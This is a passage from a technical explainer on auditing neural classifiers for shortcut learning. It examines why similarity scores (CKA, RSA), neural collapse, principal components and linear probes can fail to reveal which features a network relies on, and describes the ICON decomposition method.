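The theorem is about transfer between tasks, not shortcuts, and it covers only changes to the output layer. But the same form of argument applies to shortcuts: if a quantity depends on something outside the representation, the representation alone can't determine it.

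Sweeney also tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Every prompt for a given dataset ended in "The answer is", and only the expected answer words varied, for example Yes/No or True/False. The activations at that position were therefore identical, yet training on one pair of words helped with some pairs much more than with others. Activation similarity identified the best training source 20% of the time, which is chance, while a method that also used the model's errors identified it 66.7% of the time. Representations can still be informative when they are free to vary. Across 100 ordinary text domains, activation similarity alone did about as well as the full method (46.3% against 45.7%, where chance is about 4%).

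Real classifiers can also share a representation. In last-layer retraining, an engineer freezes a trained network's encoder, discards its readout and fits a new one on held-out data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, did this on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds. They varied the ratio of minority examples (the conflicting ones, in Waterbirds) to majority examples in the held-out data from 5% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy clearly improved over ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so worst-group accuracy changed while every distance, cluster and principal component in the final representation stayed the same.

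### Two encoders, nearly the same activations

The models can also have separate encoders. The core encoder outputs only $c$, the shortcut encoder outputs only $s$, and each readout returns that number unchanged. If every example in the audit data is aligned, $c = s$ for all of them, so the two models have identical activations even though they share no feature.

With some conflicting examples, the similarity is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the share of aligned examples among $N$ inputs. Each column of activations has mean zero and entries of $\pm 1$, so $X^\top X = Y^\top Y = N$. The product $Y^\top X$ adds 1 for each aligned example and subtracts 1 for each conflicting one, which gives $N(2a - 1)$. Therefore

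$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{N^2 (2a-1)^2}{N \cdot N} = (2a - 1)^2$$

RSA with ordinary distances gives almost the same number when $N$ is large, because a centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes.

| Share of aligned examples | Accuracy of the core rule | Accuracy of the shortcut rule | CKA with a shared encoder | CKA with separate encoders |
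|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 1 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 1 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The formula assumes balanced classes. In the Waterbirds training set, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, a pure bird encoder and a pure background encoder would score 0.75.

An auditor can't tell from a score of 0.81 alone whether two networks use different decision rules or differ only by a little noise. Two networks that both encode only the core feature would also get 0.81 if each had independent random variation with one ninth of the feature's variance.

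The individual points are more informative than the score. Among 1,000 pictures with 99% alignment, there are ten in which the shortcut conflicts with the true class. The core encoder puts each of these ten in the cluster of its true class, and the shortcut encoder puts it in the other cluster. Someone who can identify the ten pictures and look up where they fall can therefore tell which rule an encoder uses. A score of 0.96 computed over all 1,000 pictures does not show where those ten fall.

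### When the same function has many geometries

These models are artificial, so it is fair to ask how much freedom real solutions have. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered this exactly for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, with hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ leaves the output alone, because

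$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 = W_2 W_1$$

The table of dot products between hidden representations, however, changes from $X^\top W_1^\top W_1 X$ to $X^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q W_1 X$, where each column of $X$ is one input. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, provided the readout ignores it or cancels it out. Braun and colleagues derived equations for all the weights that reach the lowest possible error. They conclude that the same function can arise from different representations and that the same representation can support different functions. To illustrate this, they took a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's predicted labels on the training set.

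In the toy model, suppose an auditor compares two candidates with a trusted model that encodes only the core feature $c$. The harmless candidate encodes $(c, 10s)$, with the spurious feature $s$ stretched tenfold, but its readout uses only $c$, so it computes the same function as the trusted model. The shortcut candidate encodes and uses only $s$. With 95% aligned data, both candidates get a CKA score of 0.81. With uncorrelated data, the harmless candidate scores 0.01 and the shortcut candidate 0. The spurious feature also makes up 99% of the harmless candidate's variance on the uncorrelated data, so a plot of principal components would suggest that the classifier relies almost entirely on backgrounds. Removing the correlation from the audit data does not prevent this false alarm, because it comes from a feature that the readout ignores.

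*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows the same separation in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the problem of telling whether two inputs differ. The solutions formed two families that computed different functions and had nearly uncorrelated geometries. The researchers then changed the networks by adding neurons with no net effect on the output, copying neurons or rescaling them. These changes could make the geometries nearly unrelated in networks with the same function, and highly similar in networks with different functions.

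They also prove that, if the hidden layer is wide enough, the RSA correlation with any chosen reference geometry can come arbitrarily close to $+1$ or $-1$ without changing the function the network computes. This holds for ReLU networks and high-dimensional inputs such as images. For $P$ test inputs, $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ neurons beyond the minimum are enough, which is 4,949 for 100 images. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such extreme cases.

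Models with slightly different outputs can also have very different representations. According to earlier theory, if two models from a broad family, including standard classifiers and many language models, have exactly the same output probabilities, an invertible linear map must relate their final representations. This holds only if there are more possible outputs than the representation has dimensions, a condition that a language model can easily meet but a two-class bird classifier with many units can't. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They construct pairs of models whose outputs become arbitrarily close while no linear map relates their representations. They also found quite dissimilar representations in trained image classifiers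 with similarly good performance. A change in geometry between two training runs is thus weak evidence that the decision rule has changed.

Geometry does reflect function under some conditions. Braun and colleagues show that the linear solutions with the smallest weights all share one geometry, which the training data determine. Robustness to random changes in the weights also selects for a fixed geometry, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Theiss and colleagues derive a similar result for nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function removes the features that don't affect the output and scales the rest by how much they contribute. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), raw linear CKA still depends on the arbitrary weights a network can give its features, and agreement returns once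 that arbitrariness is removed.

This helps with the stretched background, since a network with the smallest possible weights would not encode a feature that its readout ignores. It gives an auditor some reason to trust the geometry of networks trained with a penalty on large weights, though a penalty doesn't guarantee that training reaches the minimum. It doesn't help with the pair of separate encoders, because their activations still coincide wherever $c = s$, even if both have the smallest possible weights.

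### Neural collapse

The final representation of a classifier can become so orderly that it contains no trace of how the network reached its answers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers of three architectures on seven datasets with equally large classes. They continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training data, and observed four trends:

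- The representations within each class contracted towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The readout's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer became the class with the nearest mean.

The means form a simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten. Papyan and colleagues associate this structure with better generalisation, robustness and interpretability, so an auditor might well take it as a sign of a healthy model.

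In a fully collapsed network, the representation of a training picture depends only on its label. If two networks have both collapsed on the same training set, the distances between their representations of the training pictures are the same up to scale, and RSA and CKA give the two networks a similarity score of 1, whichever features they used. For example, one network may have learned to classify the pictures by the birds, while the other used the backgrounds and memorised the exceptions.

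The standard theory of collapse supports the same point. *CÆNL* (2026) describes a widely used model in which the representations are free variables that training can place wherever they lower the loss. The model does not include the input, so it contains no information about birds or backgrounds. *CÆNL* also notes that the theory leaves out how real networks learn features, and that collapse can coexist with poor generalisation. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to more realistic architectures.

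Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, examined what happens when the training data contain a shortcut. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a version in which each class usually came with its own kind of image damage, such as blur or frost. In 5% of the training pictures, the damage did not match the class. They measured the contraction within classes as

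$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\, \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means and $\dagger$ the pseudo-inverse. The measure is zero at full collapse.

On the ordinary pictures, this measure and two others fell to zero as expected. On the biased ones, training had two stages. During roughly the first 60 passes through the data, accuracy on the aligned examples rose quickly and their representations moved towards the simplex. Training then reduced the loss on the conflicting examples to zero, but accuracy on such examples remained low and their representations did not collapse properly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted them. Once the early structure was in place, the few conflicting examples could hardly change it, though they did prevent full collapse.

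Wang and colleagues expect that without any conflicting examples, a network that has learned the shortcut would reach the full simplex, as networks do on unbiased data. They did not run that experiment, but the toy model is consistent with their expectation. For the shortcut encoder, $\mathrm{NC}_1$ is 0.12 with 95% aligned examples, 0.02 with 99% and exactly zero with 100%. For the core encoder, it is zero in all three cases. Full collapse on data without conflicting examples is therefore no evidence about which feature a network uses.

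Incomplete collapse can be a useful warning if the auditor measures aligned and conflicting examples separately, as Wang and colleagues did. The test is less informative in tasks with only two classes, such as Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues point out that the readout weights for two classes always fit the simplex, so checking them reveals nothing. Contraction can also mislead, because the conflicting examples of a class can all gather in the single wrong cluster, whereas with ten classes they scatter among the other nine. $\mathrm{NC}_1$ computed on the conflicting examples alone would then be low, even though all of them are misplaced. It is safer to check which class mean each conflicting example is closest to.

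A network can even lose accuracy as it moves towards collapse. *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) considers training data in which some sick patients from one group are labelled "healthy". Early in training, the network places most of these patients near the average of the sick class, which is medically right but counts as poor collapse. Later it moves them to the healthy class to match their labels. In theory, all groups can then have the same collapsed geometry, while accuracy on correctly labelled data drops. The cause here is wrong labels rather than a shortcut, but in both cases the geometry reflects how well the network fits its training labels.

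Collapse is also less common in practice than this discussion might suggest. Hill and colleagues initially suspected that collapse explained the bias of ordinary classifiers, and they tracked $\mathrm{NC}_1$ during training on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training time, and $\mathrm{NC}_1$ had still not approached zero after more than three times as many steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The classifiers in these benchmarks became biased without full collapse, which is best treated as a limiting case.

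### What geometry can still distinguish

The argument applies when the two features coincide in the audit data or when the measurement leaves out the readout. An auditor can often address both conditions.

For the final layer, the auditor can include the readout by multiplying each representation by the readout's weights before measuring anything. In the toy model with a shared encoder, this turns the core model's representation into $c$ and the shortcut model's into $s$, and the stretched background disappears because its weight is zero. The two models now differ as if they had separate encoders, so the auditor can use conflicting examples to tell them apart. A middle layer has no such list of weights, because everything after it acts as its readout, so the auditor has to intervene on the activations instead.

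Conflicting examples are harder to replace. Even a few are useful if the auditor examines them separately. Without any, the outputs are no more informative than the geometry, as in the translation example, where the data contained no female doctors.

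## What similarity scores and principal components miss

Ordinary training can produce networks that share one geometry but use different decision rules, though most of the examples so far came from algebra or from networks that researchers had rearranged on purpose. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They planted a shortcut, or spurious feature, in the training data, so there was no doubt about which rule each network had learned.

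### A network that relies on one pixel

The researchers trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used the activations in its last convolutional layer to compute the typical distance between each pair of classes, 45 distances in all. A search program then found ten positions in the image, one per class, so that the distances between positions ranked in nearly the same order as the distances between classes (a rank correlation above 0.90). If the activations for cats were close to those for dogs and far from those for ships, the cat position would tend to be near the dog position and far from the ship position. The researchers added one pixel to each picture at its class's position and trained more copies of VGG-16 on the altered pictures.

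These copies classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was present and at about chance when it was missing. The original network was equally accurate with or without the pixel. Yet on pictures that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the original and a copy was close to the ceiling, which is roughly the score between two normally trained networks.

Dujmović and colleagues use the term "mimic effect" for cases where systems that transform their inputs in very different ways end up with similar geometries. The effect requires what they call a second-order confound, a spurious feature that accompanies the class and whose distances between classes also match those of the features the other system uses. Two classes have only one distance between their averages, so any feature that separates them meets the matching condition. With ten classes, all 45 distances have to match at least roughly.

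In two further conditions, the pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances. Those networks depended on the pixel just as heavily, but their RSA scores with the original network were much lower, so RSA detected a difference in these two conditions. On pictures without the pixel, the scores were low in all three conditions.

A similarity score depends on the test inputs, which is called the modulation effect. For example, suppose one system compares two-dimensional points by the straight-line distance between them, and another by the angle between them as seen from the origin. Two clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two systems produce nearly the same similarity table. Clusters centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8) are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so the tables largely stop agreeing.

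The score depends on where the pixels are, which it should not if the pixel network and the original shared a representation and differed only in the layers after it. The choice of test pictures is a more serious objection. CIFAR-10 varies so much within classes that the researchers kept only five pictures per class, the ones whose activations best matched the class average. This selection gives more weight to the distances between classes, which the pixel positions were designed to match, so a random sample might have given a weaker effect.

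That doubt applies less to the repeat with monkeys. It used 3,200 pictures in eight categories and recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The shortcut was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the networks that learned it started from random weights, so they had no features left over from earlier training on photographs. When the distances between patch positions matched the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings, a network that relied entirely on the patch scored as high on similarity to those recordings as a network trained on natural images, even though the monkeys had seen the pictures without patches. Scores were again much lower for the other placements, and the analysis over all 3,200 pictures gave qualitatively similar results.

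In both experiments, the researchers had fitted the positions to a target. In their last study, which used human brain data, they instead placed the pixels by hand according to an ordinary hierarchy, with animate things near one another and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. This placement matched the score of a normally trained network, but random placement did not. Real features often follow such a hierarchy, since cats and dogs resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape.

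The published version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that second-order confounds probably exist in the image sets that researchers use. The longer preprint concedes that the simulations cannot show whether they do. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide some evidence from real data. In a controlled experiment on the same macaque recordings, they found that a good part of the networks' score for predicting neural activity came from the backgrounds of the pictures, not the objects. That score measures prediction, not RSA, but the researchers had not planted a confound in the data.

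### Variance is a poor guide to importance

A second problem arises even without a confound. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks answered both without error on new data. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

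The readout can make up for a feature's lower variance by giving it larger weights. If each feature lies along a single direction and one has ten times the variance of the other, its standard deviation is about 3.2 times as large, so a weight about 3.2 times as large gives the weaker feature the same influence. Lampinen and colleagues also tested this influence directly by shifting the activations along each feature's concept direction. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its other answer, and the hard feature needed the smaller shift.

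The order of learning is one of two causes that explain most of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance due to that feature keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is getting better at the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways. To work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". No linear map turns the intermediate steps of one method into those of the other. The variance from the hard computation is therefore spread over many directions. To count all of it, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all patterns of the relevant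 inputs explained together. The gap vanished only when they did this and also trained the hard feature first. An auditor could not normally repeat that analysis, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs the hidden feature depends on.

Principal component plots are also biased toward easy features. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters separated by the easy feature, with the values of the hard feature mixed together inside each. With only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard question. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together, did somewhat better with one easy feature but failed in the same way as more were added.

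Similarity scores inherit it too. Suppose a network's activations are $(\sqrt{10}\,e,\, h)$, where the easy feature $e$ and the hard feature $h$ are independent and each equals $\pm 1$. Linear CKA with networks that encode only one of the two is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{e} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.995, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{h} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.10$$

Lampinen and colleagues compared trained networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA) and found that a network that can answer a hard question looks almost identical to one that can't. Some networks trained on the same hard features even scored as less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy features. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance made little difference.

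The bias toward easy features has exceptions. Residual networks (ResNets) trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape gave more variance to shape than to colour or texture, although they learned colour first. Small networks fully trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. An investigator therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the dominant feature is the easiest.

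None of these features was a shortcut, because each had its own output. In a bird classifier, the network can use either the bird or the background to predict the same output. Shortcuts are usually easy to learn, so they often dominate the variance, which is a fair reason to look at principal components early in an audit. But the background can dominate just because the network learned it first, so separate clusters of water and land pictures are only a reason to test whether the network relies on the background.

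The opposite error, overlooking a feature because it explains little variance, is more dangerous. A rare spurious feature can explain almost no variance and still decide the network's answer wherever it occurs. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount and appears in a share $p$ of the inputs, the variance it adds is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 for a feature in half the inputs and about 0.01 for a feature in 1% of them. A hospital's stamp on 1% of X-rays would therefore add only about 4% as much variance as an equally strong feature present in half, though it might decide the diagnosis on every X-ray that has it. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, features present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

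Variance does help predict which features a new model will rely on when it reuses a representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A dominant background that is harmless in one model could therefore become a shortcut in another model that reuses its encoder.

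A system can compute with a feature even when that feature is hard to find in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them. Each step turns one encrypted representation into another, and decrypting the last one gives the same result as the ordinary computation. The system uses the features throughout, but the encryption is designed to stop anyone from reading them. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces anything like it.

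### Other things that move a score

CKA gives leading components even more weight than their share of the variance would suggest. If two representations have the same principal directions, with spreads $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ along them, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \mu_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^4}}$$

CKA depends on the fourth power of the spread along each direction, so large spreads count far more than small ones. If a representation has a spread of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 99 others, deleting those 99 directions removes about half of the variance, but the CKA score between the original and what remains is still 0.995.

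In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested the similarity score CKA on the language model BERT. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until CKA rated the result as more different from the original than a second BERT trained from another random start. They had to remove 97% of the components to reach that point. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

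An older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, detected the change after about 85%, when the probe was at 70%. It rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared gaps that remain. For the example with 100 directions, it gives 0.58 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2, so it is useful alongside CKA. RSA adds less. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) notes that CKA favors dominant components, but its CKA and RSA scores still correlated at 0.91 across brain regions.

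Ding and colleagues also found that similarity scores can carry information about a shortcut. They used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained, with different random seeds, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs such as "The judge thanked the senator" and "The senator thanked the judge". These two sentences contain the same words, but the first does not imply the second, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets such pairs wrong. Ding and colleagues compared each copy with the most accurate one, using only activations on ordinary sentences. Copies with more distant representations tended to do worse on the difficult pairs, with rank correlations of 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes distance.

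Geometry measured on ordinary data partly tracked reliance on the shortcut, but the researchers needed the difficult pairs to choose the reference model. The result also did not carry over to harder tests involving antonyms, numbers or damaged images, where no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

The inputs themselves can inflate a score. Two pictures that resemble each other pixel by pixel will probably have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared first-layer activations on 20 pictures. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA score of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar pictures scored only 0.95. Their correction starts with the similarity table $K$ of each network and the table $K^0$ of the raw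 inputs, and subtracts as much of the latter as a linear regression can account for:

$$K_{\text{corrected}} = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

With corrected tables, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. In larger tests, the correction helped mainly in the first half of the network. An auditor should also keep the uncorrected score. A large background accounts for much of the pixel similarity between pictures, so subtracting that similarity may remove part of the pattern that would reveal a shortcut.

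Small samples cause a separate error. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the usual CKA estimate hardly changed when the researchers shuffled real neural data so that activations no longer matched their inputs. A debiased estimate avoids this problem. Training a model to raise its CKA score also does not guarantee that representations will be more alike on new data. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), training to make different people's neural representations more alike raised CKA within the training batches, but agreement on held-out data, measured by RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the weight on similarity increased.

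### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi argue the opposing case, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike. They formalize this idea in theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one representation into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling.

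Hardness, in this theory, is a count. Let $m(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinearity a network has to use in order to bring its loss down to $\varepsilon$, and let $d$ be the number of units in the layer. If two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, and the first of them reaches that loss, then

$$\text{share of matching units} \;\ge\; \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

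According to a further theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer and their earlier layers are minimal, then those earlier layers are strongly aligned, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Minimal means roughly that no unit duplicates another. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for sufficiently hard tasks. They also cite experiments in which recurrent networks trained on harder tasks developed more similar dynamics.

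A shortcut undermines the hardness condition. Since $m(\varepsilon)$ is a minimum over all networks that reach the loss, it depends on the easiest rule that the data allow, however hard the intended task is. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, the core feature requires a nonlinear combination of two inputs, but the network can pass the spurious input $x_3$ straight through. If $x_3$ always equals the label, $m(\varepsilon)$ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any matching units. If $x_3$ equals the label 95% of the time, the shortcut alone can lower the loss to 0.20, so $m(\varepsilon)$ is still zero for any $\varepsilon$ above that. To reach a lower loss, a network must also use something else, which may be the core feature or memorised exceptions.

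Even when their conditions hold, the theorems cover alignment only on the task's own inputs. If the bird and background match in all of those inputs, a network that relies on the bird and one that relies on the background can still be perfectly aligned.

Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to use complex tasks with natural stimuli because these are "likely to avoid spurious too-simple solutions". This is reasonable advice for designing an experiment but less useful for auditing a finished model, since classifying birds from photographs looks like a hard task even when a model can do it using the backgrounds. They also expect $m(\varepsilon)/d$ to be moderate or high in large vision and language models, but they infer this from how such models improve with size and have not measured it.

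The experiments with planted features fit this reading fairly well. The pixel networks had an easy task, and their similarity to a normal network varied with an arbitrary choice of pixel positions. Lampinen and colleagues' networks fit the theory less well, because those trained on the same hard features often looked less alike than those trained on easy ones. This doesn't refute the theory, since nobody checked whether the networks were minimal and the theory does not guarantee high raw RSA scores. But it does show that a difficult task is not enough to make RSA scores high. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that much of the agreement researchers observe may arise because the systems share mainly their easiest features, which dominate every representation.

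### Reading a high or low score

The comparison of a suspect model with a trusted baseline is an established way to look for shortcuts, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes, though it does not indicate which part of an image is responsible. A single number from such a comparison means little without reference values. An auditor can obtain them as follows:

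1. Compute the score between networks with random weights, and between two training runs of the trusted recipe, on the same inputs. These give a practical floor and ceiling.
2. Train a few networks with a planted shortcut of known strength and score them too. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) has a suitable design, with groups of five networks trained on data in which the planted feature always gives away the label, does so for a fixed share of the examples, or is random.
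3. Repeat the comparison on inputs in which the suspected feature is absent or unrelated to the label. Don't use conflicting examples alone. With two classes, the background is then an exact mirror image of the label, and the formula $(2a-1)^2$ from the toy model gives 1 again, just as it does when every example is aligned.
4. Remove the leading principal components from both representations and compute the score once more, to see whether the agreement extends beyond the dominant features.

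Two networks can have a high similarity score on ordinary data and still use completely different decision rules, as the pixel networks do. The score deserves more weight if it stays high through the third and fourth steps and Procrustes distance also indicates a close match. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a nearly perfect linear CKA score guarantees a close match after rotation and rescaling, but the score must be very close to 1, since it can be 0.995 even when half the variance has been lost. Even a perfect score does not account for the readout.

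A low similarity score against a trusted model can come from a shortcut, a harmless feature with a large variance, or a different way of computing the same thing. The score is more informative if it is well below the scores between separate runs of the trusted recipe, and if it drops when one particular feature changes in the inputs. In the pixel experiment, removing the pixel lowered the score for the network whose score had been near the ceiling. Such a drop is evidence that at least one of the two models encodes the feature, so the auditor knows which feature to test for reliance.

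## What probes and concept directions do and do not show

After a comparison points to a feature, such as the background, the usual next step is to fit a linear probe for it. The probe is typically a logistic regression, or a linear regression for a quantity such as age, and is scored on how well it predicts the feature on pictures left out of the fitting. Its weights also give a concept direction, an alternative to the difference between averages. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how the model's output responds when the activations shift along that direction.

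A probe can detect a feature that the model does not use, and it can learn a feature that merely accompanied the intended one in the probe's own training data. In the toy model, the core encoder outputs only the bird, $c$, and discards the background. If 95% of the audit data are aligned, a probe for the background scores 95% on this encoder's activations, because the bird predicts the background in 95% of cases. A probe for the bird also scores 95% on the shortcut encoder, which discards the bird. With uncorrelated audit data, both scores drop to 50%. But if the encoder keeps the background and the readout does not use it, a probe can detect the unused background whatever audit data are chosen, because the background is present in the activations.

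Concept directions merge in the same way. Almost all the people with beards or neckties in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, are men. Erogullari and colleagues found that the directions for beards and neckties nearly coincide, and that pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) describe this result and attribute such errors to the practice of testing one feature at a time.

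### Dividing up a layer's variance

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, measures how much of a layer's variance each feature explains, given the other features and the correct answer. It requires a list of candidate features and a few hundred inputs with labels for all of them. The steps are:

1. Put the labels for all candidate features, and the correct answers, into a table $C$ with one row per input. Put the layer's activations for the same inputs into a table $H$. Rescale every column to mean zero and standard deviation 1.
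2. Find the weighted mix of the columns of $C$ and the weighted mix of the columns of $H$ that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares. Call the mix of activations $h_1$.
3. Subtract from each table what its own mix accounts for, and repeat on the remainder to get $h_2$, $h_3$ and so on. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
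4. For each $h_i$, rank the features by the size of their weights in the matching mix. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts $h_i$, and credit each feature $k$ with the extra variance it explains, $\Delta_{i,k}$.
5. Add up each feature's credit and divide by the variance of the whole layer:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(k) = \sum_i \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2\, \Delta_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

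Here $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly each unit in the layer varies with $h_i$. The shares of all the features, the share of the correct answer and an unexplained remainder sum to 1 at every layer.

On the toy model's core encoder, with 95% aligned data, the correct answer ranks above the background in step 4 and explains all the variance, so the background's share is zero. On the shortcut encoder, the background's share is 100%. ICON therefore distinguishes the two encoders clearly, while a probe for the background would have similar accuracy on both, 95% on the core encoder and 100% on the shortcut encoder.

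The ranking in step 4 is a convention, though, because the data don't determine which of two correlated features should get the variance they share. If the encoder outputs both $c$ and $s$, the correct answer and the background have exactly equal weights. Whichever one the software puts first then gets 90% of the layer's variance, and the other gets about 5%. The tie disappears at the output, because the core model's output follows only $c$. This is a good reason to follow Rane and colleagues' advice to read the shares across several layers, up to the output, rather than at just one.

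The researchers first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a generator of small artificial images. Each image was annotated with 100 features, of which only 15 affected the picture. Another 82 affected neither the picture nor the label, so their true importance was zero, although 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and used the generator's known causes to calculate how much of each layer's variance each feature produced. They then compared these true shares with the estimates from ICON and seven other methods, including probes and two versions of TCAV. The error ranges from 0, when the shares match exactly, to 1, when they do not overlap at all.

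| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant features rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes assigned to the irrelevant features grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The importance ICON assigned to them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. One layer before the output, ICON's error also stayed near 0.20 as the list of features grew from 5 to 100, while the errors of all the other methods rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

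At the output, the best of the other methods was partial $R^2$, which fits an ordinary regression on all the features and measures how much worse the fit becomes when one is left out. An auditor who has many labelled inputs and wants to know only about the output can use it instead of ICON. The true shares in this test are also shares of variance, and do not measure how much the network relies on a feature. Two layers before the output, most of the true importance belonged to features that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the prediction, while at the output their share was 1–2%. A large ICON share in a middle layer therefore does not prove that the network relies on a feature, and neither does a high probe score.

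### A planted microscope and two brain-scan models

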